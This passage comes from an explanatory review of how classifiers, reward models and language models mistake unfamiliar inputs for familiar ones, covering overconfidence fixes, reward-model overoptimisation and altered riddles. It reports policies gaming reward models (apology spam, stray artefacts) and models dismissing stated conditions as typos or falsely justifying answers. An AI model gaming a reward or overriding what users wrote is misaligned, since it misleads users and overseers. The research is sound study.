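where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average clean training image of class $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the training images. The network compares the input with one template per class. A single corrupted image contains almost no usable information, but noise cancels when the network combines many images, and what remains is the class average. The strength of this signal relative to the noise grows with the square of the share of pixels that survive and in proportion to the number of images per class. Halving the share of surviving pixels therefore requires four times as many images to compensate.

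In experiments designed to match the theory, the formula predicted the networks' average outputs almost exactly when 97% of the pixels were noise. The outputs began to differ from the predictions when less than about 90% of the pixels were noise, so the formula only roughly describes the networks in the 80% experiment.

The ideal denoiser leads to the same rule. If all the training examples have the same length, its weight for example $x_i$ is proportional to $\exp(y \cdot x_i/\sigma^2)$. When the noise is very large, the exponent is small, and $e^u$ is close to $1+u$. Adding up the weights of all the examples in class $i$, with $C$ equally common classes, gives

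$$P(\text{class } i \mid y) \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{y \cdot (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The most probable class is again the one that Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived, but its probability is barely above $1/C$. Large noise therefore justifies choosing the nearest known class, but not being confident in it.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested simple networks on known classes, so any conclusion about new inputs is an inference. The rule cannot reject an input, so it would give a letter the label of the digit whose template the letter overlaps most. A small detail that makes the input new, such as the straight edge of a B, changes few pixels and would barely affect the comparison. Training a network to cope with very heavy damage could therefore make it less sensitive to such details.

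### Training for lower confidence

Ordinary training doesn't penalize high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but developers can add training examples for which it is penalized. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to be as misleading as possible. The digit classifier's average confidence fell from 46% to 10% on noise and from 65% to 24% on clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on letters. Confidence also still grew with distance after this training. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to about $3\times10^{15}$ for the digit classifier, but stayed at 9.9 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

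Noise looks nothing like a letter, so examples closer to the known classes might work better. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, made such examples by blending training images that an autoencoder had turned into codes. They divided the space of codes into cells, one per training image, and looked for neighbouring cells whose codes pointed in very different directions. They blended the codes from each such pair and decoded the result into an ambiguous picture, often with features of two classes. These pictures made up half of each training batch, and the network learned to give every class equal probability on them.

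| Network trained on | New pictures | Average confidence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84.2% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 64.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | Photographs of places | 48.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.3% | 61.9% |

The method reduced confidence on letters much more than training on noise did. But the reductions were small for ImageNet, which has far more classes and larger pictures, and confidence rose in the last case. Even the 50% confidence on letters is far above the 10% that an even split among the digits would give.

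The method made classifiers less accurate on familiar inputs in Tang and colleagues' own tests, although they describe it as reducing overconfidence without sacrificing that accuracy. The error rate on ordinary test pictures rose from 5.8% to 7.5% for CIFAR-10, from 0.67% to 1.00% for digits and from 23.9% to 26.4% for ImageNet. A developer who expects few new inputs might reasonably decide not to use the method.

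## Reward models scoring unfamiliar responses

A classifier can spread its probability across several classes when a picture is unfamiliar. A reward model outputs only one number, so a mediocre response and one the model has no basis for judging can get the same middling score. When developers train a language model on these scores, its responses can become less and less like the ones in the reward model's training data.

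### The Bradley–Terry loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that the preferred response $y^+$ beats the rejected one $y^-$, given the prompt $x$:

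$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

$$L = -\log P(y^+ \succ y^-)$$

If the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected one −1, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101 and 99 would give the same loss as 1 and −1. Developers could add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing the loss.

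The loss also has no term for a response that isn't in any training pair. Its score depends on network weights that were fitted to other responses. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, helpfulness and the number of apologies. In every training pair, the preferred response is one unit more helpful and contains one more apology. The gap between the scores is the sum of the two weights, so weights of 2 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 1 and 1.

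The first version gives a score of 0 to a response that consists of ten apologies and no help, while the second gives it 10. Both give 2 to an ordinary preferred response, which has one unit of helpfulness and one apology. The second version would therefore assign a 99.97% probability to people preferring the ten apologies to the ordinary response.

Training constrains a feature even less if it never differs within a pair. If the two responses in every pair are alike in whether page numbers interrupt the story, the weight for page numbers can take any value without affecting the loss. A high score for page numbers would therefore be an accident, unlike a high score for apologies, which at least reflects something that good responses had in common.

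### How selection finds the overrated responses

Even rare errors of this kind matter because developers often use best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If one response in 200 is badly overrated, a set of 4 contains at least one such response about 2% of the time, and a set of 512 does about 92% of the time. When a set contains one, it is likely to be picked.

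Training has a similar effect because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, so a rare kind of response that the reward model overrates can become the usual kind. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy (the language model being trained) keeps changing. The scores therefore become less reliable as training goes on.

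Even if a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses were random, selecting the highest-scoring responses would favor those it overrated. A drop in quality under heavy selection is therefore not by itself evidence that the model mistakes unfamiliar responses for damaged familiar ones.

Researchers call this drop overoptimisation. True quality first rises with the score, then falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the pattern for learned reward models in 2023, and it still appears in newer training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions. A cheap AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, the same judge and a stronger one from another developer graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult medical prompts.

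Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The two judges' scores couldn't move in opposite directions if the stronger judge were just too strict by a constant amount, though it may still make mistakes.

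Yang and colleagues blame general criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. When they left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the drop on science questions shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points. Their judge was a general language model with written criteria, not a Bradley–Terry reward model, so the runs show how a proxy fails when a policy is optimized against it but give little evidence about how preference training affects scores.

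*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added penalties to learned preference scores during training as unwanted habits appeared. It introduced one at step 117 in a counselling task, for over-elaborate mirroring of what the client had said, and one at step 175 in a story-writing task, for stray document artefacts in the middle of the narrative. The mirroring looks like an exaggerated form of something good counsellors do. The artefacts are harder to explain as a resemblance to good stories, and may be closer to the page-number example.

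### Familiar features in unfamiliar responses

A reward model's confidence is the gap between its scores. If the model mistakes an unfamiliar response for a damaged familiar one, that gap must be about as large as it is for ordinary responses.

Huang and colleagues describe a case that comes close. Their reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. The most natural explanation is that apologies had accompanied good responses in the training pairs, as in the example with two weights. But this is one illustrated case without measurements, and it could also be extrapolation, if the tenth apology raises the score as much as the first.

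Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different parts of a preference dataset, so that 20 copies trained on each pair and 5 did not. They measured how much ranking a pair correctly depends on having trained on it by taking the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of ranking it correctly. They repeated this on a second dataset.

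The copies relied more on simple features, such as length, to rank pairs they had not trained on. They tended to rank such a pair correctly if people had preferred the longer response or the one that complied with the request. They usually had to memorise pairs in which people had preferred a refusal or a very short answer, sometimes a single word. In the dataset with responses from 21 chatbots, the reward models also strongly favoured the style of particular chatbots, and did much worse on unseen pairs in which people had preferred a response from one of the others.

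This fits the pattern of mistaking a new input for a familiar one if the familiar case can be a general type of response. A long, compliant answer gets the score that long, compliant answers usually deserve, even when the question called for one word. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models rely on cues like these when responses are further outside their training distribution. But their held-out pairs came from different users in the same datasets, so the pairs were unseen but not really new in kind. The analysis also finds only associations, so it doesn't establish what causes the scores.

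Edited responses can test more directly whether a cue affects the score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six ways to make an answer look better without improving it, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. The paper uses GPT-4o to add one of these features to rejected responses while keeping their meaning and quality the same, then trains reward models to keep ranking the edited response below the preferred one. Three reward models became better at resisting superficial cues, and their general ability to judge answers stayed largely the same. These pairs differ from the four-eared rabbit because the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. They show that a reward model responds to the wrong features, but not how it would handle a response that is good or bad in a new way.

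### Scores that follow likely text

The familiar material can come from the preference pairs or from the underlying language model's pretraining text.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, across 69 such shifts. Some models did impressively well. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programming answers was right about 84% of US history questions. But the same kind of model failed on examples designed to reveal what it had learned. One simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks, offers $100 for an answer in capitals, and tells the responder not to use capitals. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher when the prompt offered a reward for it.

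The researchers compared the reward model with a simple rule that always picks the response to which a pretrained language model assigns a higher probability. Averaged over the test sets, the two agreed on 70% of examples, while the reward model was correct on 66%. Two unrelated rules that were each correct 66% of the time would agree on about 55%. The reward model's choices therefore matched the more probable response slightly more often than the response that followed the instruction.

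It isn't clear why. The reward model's last layer started from random values, so nothing built into it favoured likely text. Perhaps it learned likelihood as a shortcut, because good responses in the training data were often the likelier ones. It should then have relied on the shortcut more when the shortcut had worked better in training, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that reward models more easily pick up features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

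Larger models had higher average accuracy on the broad shifts but not on the examples designed to expose specific failures, and they shared more of their mistakes with the likely-text rule. These were early models with at most 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) reported that the choice of base model affects a reward model's values as well as its performance.

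An implicit reward model uses a language model's own probabilities as the score, with no separate scoring layer. According to *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, 2026), such models rely more on superficial features of the wording than ordinary reward models do. They often do worse than ordinary reward models both when the wording changes and on responses like those in training.

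The GENIES result is evidence that reward models broadly fall back on the familiar, since their scores favour responses that resemble typical text. It is weaker evidence that a model treats a particular new response as a damaged version of a known one. The good results on history questions also show that an unfamiliar subject doesn't always lead to wrong scores.

### Closer to the training data but less certain

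In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour hurts, the opposite of what we would expect if reward models failed mainly because responses move away from their training data. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model directly on preference pairs, with three settings for how strongly it had to stay near its starting behaviour. They then trained each version further on school-level maths problems, using the average score of three reward models.

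The most restricted policy produced the responses closest to the reward models' training data, as measured by the models' internal features, but the three reward models disagreed about those responses most. The average disagreement was 1.80 for the least restricted policy, 2.03 for the middle one and 2.09 for the most restricted. The paper's measure of damage from overoptimisation rose in the same order, from 31 to 43 to 146.

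This is evidence against the idea that distance from the training data explains the errors. It is less clear evidence against the idea that models mistake new responses for familiar ones, because a model making that mistake might well give a new response familiar-looking internal features. The growing disagreement between reward models is harder to explain this way, since models that all matched a response to the same familiar case should give it similar scores. They might have matched it to different cases, or the errors might have nothing to do with resemblance.

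The experiment is too small to settle the question, since three results in random order would line up this way one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues also measured distance from the average of the training examples, and a response can be close to the average of a varied collection without resembling anything in it. According to the explanation in the paper's introduction, the restricted policy moves into sparsely covered regions, but this conflicts with the distances reported later. The first step in that explanation, a loss of variety in the policy's word choices, was barely visible because all three policies started with almost the same variety.

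Together, these studies suggest that reward models often overrate responses that have familiar features of good ones. They don't show that this accounts for most overoptimisation, which can also come from accidental errors or from models extrapolating learned trends.

### A penalty for unpredictable features

One remedy is to lower the score when a response looks unfamiliar. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this with a second network, the predictor. They take the reward model's internal features $T(x,y)$ for a prompt and response, and train the predictor $P(x,y)$ to reproduce them. It trains only on typical responses, which the language model itself writes, so nobody has to label them. Its error should stay small on similar responses and grow on unusual ones. The corrected score is

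$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Robotics and game-playing researchers have used similar prediction errors as a bonus, to encourage a program to explore new situations. Yu and colleagues reverse the sign. The error does some of the work of the evidence in Bayes' rule, as in many novelty detectors.

They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They then tested best-of-N selection on GSM8K, on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

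| Test set | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly at large N instead of falling. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 responses gave the right answer only 1.7% of the time, and ignoring the reward model's score worked better than combining it with the penalty. So on tasks far from the reward model's training data, using its score to choose among many responses was worse than not using it.

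Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error of simpler ones but led to slightly worse choices, because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar responses. The features being predicted mattered more than the predictor's size. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

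In one of the paper's examples, the penalty moved a long, wrong solution from first place among 1,000 responses to 996th, and in another it moved a short, correct one from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the wrong solution probably looked unfamiliar because it ignored the required answer format. The penalty apparently favours familiar formats, which helps when correct answers tend to use them. But it could also reject good answers for being unusual, such as a correct proof that uses an unexpected method.

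The tests on maths and reasoning problems don't show how often that would happen, and the accompanying theory can't either. The theory proves that the penalty improves selection in a simplified model, where true quality depends only on features for which the learned and true scores agree. This assumption rules out responses that are good in a way the reward model hasn't learned.

Huang and colleagues instead keep updating the reward model during training. They feed it the policy's internal features, then retrain its scoring layers on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. Its accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, depending on the policy. However, the reward model's own scores determine which response in each new training pair is treated as better. If those scores already favour apologies, the updates might reinforce the error.

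### Ensembles that share an error

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their training samples or random starting points. If they disagree about a response, its average score is probably unreliable. For $K$ models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and average $\bar r$, Sahoo and colleagues measure disagreement by the standard deviation

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K (r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

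Developers can subtract some multiple of $u$ from the average, much as Yu and colleagues subtract the prediction error. Sahoo and colleagues measured disagreement but trained the policy on the plain average, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a penalty would have prevented the damage.

Disagreement among reward models reveals an error only if the models make different errors. Suppose three models score a string of apologies 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and a useful but unusual answer 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. The averages are 3 and 2, and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 1.5. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average to penalize disagreement gives 2.9 and 0.5, so the worse response's lead grows from 1 to 2.4.

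Reward models are likely to share errors when they learn from the same preference pairs or start from the same pretrained model. Separately developed models can share errors too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. The models in such an ensemble could all score a long, flattering answer too highly.

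Ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it, according to a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that Yu and colleagues cite. Yu and colleagues consider ensembles too expensive for most developers, who typically train one reward model per domain. Their penalty needs only one reward model and adds about as much computation as scoring each response again.

The prediction error could also reveal some mistakes that an ensemble's members share. A string of ten apologies is unlike a language model's normal responses, so a predictor trained on normal responses might flag it even if every reward model scored it highly. Neither method would likely catch an answer that looks ordinary but is too long.

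## Language models and altered versions of well-known problems

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, since Monday is the next day. The two versions form an edited pair, like the pictures of rabbits with two and four ears. A language model that answers the second version by saying the horse is named Sunday has probably treated it as the original riddle.

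### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 30 pairs of riddles. Each pair consisted of a real riddle from the internet and a version with a few words changed so that a literal answer would be correct. The answer to one of the originals, "What has keys but can't open locks?", is "a piano". In the altered version, the keys can open locks, so the correct answer is "a locksmith" instead of "a piano".

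Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, which gave 5,400 responses. The researchers instructed the models to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model marked the responses, and its marks agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 240. The researchers also had 100 people answer three real riddles and three altered ones each, on paper and with no time limit.

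The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

When a model got an altered riddle wrong, its explanation relied on a trick or a non-literal reading 90.8% of the time, so most of these errors were not random slips. The figure covers any trick, not just the one from the original riddle. A model that answers "a piano" has mistaken the question for a familiar riddle. Looking for new wordplay because the question sounds like a riddle is a looser version of the same mistake, since the model has misjudged the kind of question.

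The marking allowed trick answers that fitted the text. In the altered cowboy riddle, a model could still say that the horse's name was Sunday, as long as it said the cowboy left on a Monday. Stricter marking led to the same conclusions.

### Remembering a riddle

To test how well the models knew the real riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked them to continue word for word. All nine models could do this almost exactly for a famous riddle whose answer is an echo, but there were other riddles for which none could.

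The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 1.43 for the original riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. With that increase, a model that would otherwise solve 85% of the original riddles and 51% of the altered ones would solve about 89% and 44%.

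We would expect this if the models retrieve the nearest riddle they have stored. But it is only a correlation, because famous riddles might differ from obscure ones in some other way that makes their altered versions harder.

| | Real riddles recited almost exactly | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
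| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

However, a model can memorize a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite the same share of the riddles and solved nearly all the real ones, but Claude scored lowest on the altered ones and Gemini scored highest. 86.0% of Gemini's responses to the altered riddles were correct, and the study's statistical model estimates its accuracy on a typical one at 91.1%. By the same kind of estimate, Gemini used a trick on about 3% of altered riddles and Claude on 78%.

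After Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best scores on altered riddles came from the three models that could recite the fewest.

### Reasoning that overrides a condition

All nine models answered with extended reasoning switched off. In tests published in May 2025, Jang and colleagues found that some models that worked through a question step by step noticed the change to it and still gave the wrong answer.

They used 164 altered problems, 84 from competition mathematics and 80 based on ten famous puzzles. In one altered puzzle, a garage with infinitely many spaces is partly full, and the attendant has to find room for another car. In the famous version, a hotel with infinitely many rooms is full, and the manager makes room by moving every guest to the next room. The garage attendant can just point to an empty space. In another altered puzzle, the solver has to find which of 12 coins is heavier, but is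 also told that all the coins are identical.

A model can fail such a problem because it missed the change, or because it took the change in and then disregarded it. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues had another model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether the reasoning had taken in the condition. Let $p_k$ be 1 if attempt $k$ passed this check and 0 if it didn't, and let $c_k$ be 1 if the final answer was correct. Their measure, called p-pass@1, is

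$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_k c_k\, p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

p-pass@1 is the accuracy among the attempts in which the model recognized the condition. If the model recognized it in 12 of 16 attempts and got the right answer in 3 of those 12, p-pass@1 is 25%.

Several of the models let the user switch extended reasoning on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. The table gives p-pass@1 on the puzzles.

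| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B passed the check in 97% of attempts instead of 86%, but its accuracy on the puzzles fell from 64.5% to 38.0%. The check is rough, because it tested only whether part of the opening resembled the correct solution, but the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on it.

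The effect of reasoning varies between models. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more reasoning can improve results. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, its score on one set of altered mathematics problems rose from 39.1% to 53.5%.

They also cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short by making it answer after about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text). Its score on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 33.3% to 53.7%. But its score on the original problems fell from 75.4% to 31.1%, so few users would want this remedy.

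The mathematics results are less trustworthy than the puzzle results. Jang and colleagues print six altered mathematics problems with their answers, and three of them are faulty. One asks for every solution of

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$$

and lists 3 and −1. At −1 the fraction is 0/0, so the only solution is 3. The second faulty problem gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third asks for the least possible value of $a+b$, although $b$ appears nowhere in the equation and only has to be greater than 1, so no least value exists.

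If half the mathematics problems have faults like these, the scores understate every model's ability. They may be especially unfair to reasoning models, because a careful solver would lose the mark that a careless one would get by answering 3 and −1.

### Conditions that models call typing errors

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns of faulty reasoning. Some models drifted between several interpretations of the question, and some followed only part of the instructions. In the third pattern, which they call input distrust, the model writes that an unusual condition must be a typing error, a translation mistake or some other fault in the input, then drops the condition and solves the familiar problem. One model solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle this way, even though the question had explicitly ruled it out.

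Because the model's diagnosis appears in its written reasoning, anyone who monitors that reasoning may catch the error, but a user who sees only the final answer gets no warning.

The typing error that a model reports may not be the real reason it changes the problem, though. The model could already be working toward the familiar solution and mention an error only when the condition conflicts with it. Another example offers some evidence for this. The question describes a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and went on to use the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits. The model's objection was that the problem would be too easy, which doesn't imply that anyone mistyped it.

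### Old solutions to new puzzles

For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models solved nearly all the originals, but on the altered versions OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, scored 22.1% to 49.7%.

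One classic puzzle places an ant at each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a head-on collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One of the three responses stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so a user could see the substitution and object. The interpretation is understandable, because a random choice needs more than one option and the original phrase therefore looks like a mistake.

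Another response is harder to excuse. In the original puzzle, a condemned man should choose the room with the lions because they haven't eaten for years and must be dead. In the altered version, they haven't eaten for three days. The model took in the new number but still chose the lions, falsely claiming that they would be dead or too weak to be a threat.

The scores may be somewhat too low, because the markers accepted only the expected answer. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen river is also a plausible explanation, but the markers would not have accepted it.

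Their results seem to contradict Jang and colleagues on the effect of reasoning. The o3 model solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o didn't, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 didn't. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than their use of reasoning, whereas Jang and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off in one model. Later research mostly suggests that reasoning helps. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones on variations of simple problems, although their accuracy still fluctuated strongly between variations of equal difficulty. The large drops in the Qwen3 models may therefore have more to do with how their developers trained them than with reasoning in general.

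### How far the failure has shrunk

In the riddle study, progress between older and newer models was very uneven. Accuracy on altered riddles rose from 47.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is higher than the score for people, but fell from 46.1% for GPT-4.1 to 43.3% for GPT-5.4. By the first half of 2026, the failure had nearly disappeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the other eight leading models, answering without extended reasoning, still got more than half of the altered riddles wrong on average.

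Other studies from 2026 also found the failure in fairly recent models. One, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, included an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, staying is better, but several models still recommended switching. Models that didn't reason step by step did worst across the study's full set of reworded problems. However, most of those problems changed only the story and kept the original mathematics, so they test whether a model can recognise a familiar problem in disguise, which is close to the opposite of noticing that a familiar-looking problem has changed.

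The same pattern appears with questions that have no famous original. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes someone who needs a car cleaned at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. The researchers made seven models answer immediately and compared the probabilities of the two words. Six gave "walk" the higher probability in every phrasing, with average odds of at least about 9 to 1. When the researchers hid the distance, the odds shifted towards "drive" in all seven.

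They also varied the distance and repeated the exercise with a trip to a coffee shop. The models' preference for walking changed with distance in nearly the same way for both trips, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The models seem to have treated the car wash question as an ordinary one about a short trip. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows the error in full written answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. One answer mentions difficulty walking as the only reason to drive.

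In medicine, this mistake could harm patients. *MedEinst* (2026) tests models on patient cases that resemble a common pattern but contain subtle evidence against the usual diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was misled 60.9% of the time, more often than some less capable models, and larger models were generally no more robust. The paper's explanation is that larger models learn the usual patterns so well that contrary details have less effect.

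*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed some of the clues from 53 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, in which solvers work out how an unfamiliar language functions from a few translated examples. Three frontier models sometimes gave answers that nobody could derive from the remaining clues. The models may have memorised the published solutions or guessed from better-known languages, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

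High scores on ordinary puzzles don't show how well the latest models would do on altered ones. In a pilot test for *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved about 79% of 209 human-written puzzles that came without hints and 55% of 38 that came with them, but those puzzles had no altered versions. In the riddle study, the model that scored highest on real riddles scored lowest on altered ones.

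### Whether it is reasonable to assume a typing error

A near-copy of a famous problem is often a mistyped version of it. Suppose that for every 10,000 people who send a chatbot the cowboy riddle, five write "Monday" by mistake and one other person deliberately sends the altered version. A message with "Monday" in it would be a mistake five times out of six, and a model that answered with the horse's name would usually give people what they wanted. When researchers test models on deliberately altered problems, the changes are intentional, so a model that treats them as mistakes scores poorly, even though doing so is sensible in ordinary use.

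Some of the test problems strengthen this defence. The question about $a+b$ did contain an error, and "How is this possible?" is a strange question about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, unless something has gone wrong with the riddle. Developers also want models to notice users' mistakes without being asked. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Mis-prompt* on the grounds that real users seldom include instructions for handling errors.

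But the defence only works for changes that could plausibly be accidental. A person might write "Monday" for "Sunday", but nobody accidentally adds a sentence saying that all 12 coins are identical. The probability of that sentence appearing by mistake is practically zero, so the same calculation that favours the horse's name in the cowboy riddle favours the literal reading here. The defence applies even less to the car-wash question, because there is no original for the user to have mistyped.

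Jang and colleagues tested the defence directly by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. They tried three versions of this hint.

| | No hint | With a hint | Original problems, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered AIME problems | 33.3% | 38.2% to 45.3% | 75.4% |
| Altered MATH500 problems | 34.6% | 37.8% to 46.9% | 88.0% |

MATH500 is another collection of competition problems. If the model had only been making a sensible guess about the user's mistake, the hint should have closed the gap between altered and original problems. At best it closed less than a third of it. The true share could be larger, because some of the gap comes from faulty answer keys, which no hint can fix. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had similar results with instructions that banned memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Their five smaller models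 improved by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. Mistaking alterations for typing errors therefore seems to explain some of the failures but not most of them.

The human results are also evidence against the defence, but weaker evidence than they seem. People used a trick on only 11.6% of the altered riddles, so the literal reading was the natural one for them. But most of them probably didn't know the originals. They solved only about half of the real riddles, and the researchers excluded trials in which a participant had seen the riddle before. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy and his horse has no remembered answer to give. A fairer comparison would test people who already know the original riddles well.

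Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this defence. They accept that looking for a trick is appropriate for most riddles found online, but say the error is failing to check whether the question at hand needs one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results support this view, because they show that a model can know the riddles, solve the real ones and still answer most of the altered ones literally.

### Answering the question and mentioning the famous one

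A model can answer both readings, which helps the user whether they meant the question as written or mistyped it. For example, it could reply that one night after Sunday is Monday, so nothing odd has happened, and add that in the well-known riddle the cowboy also leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name.

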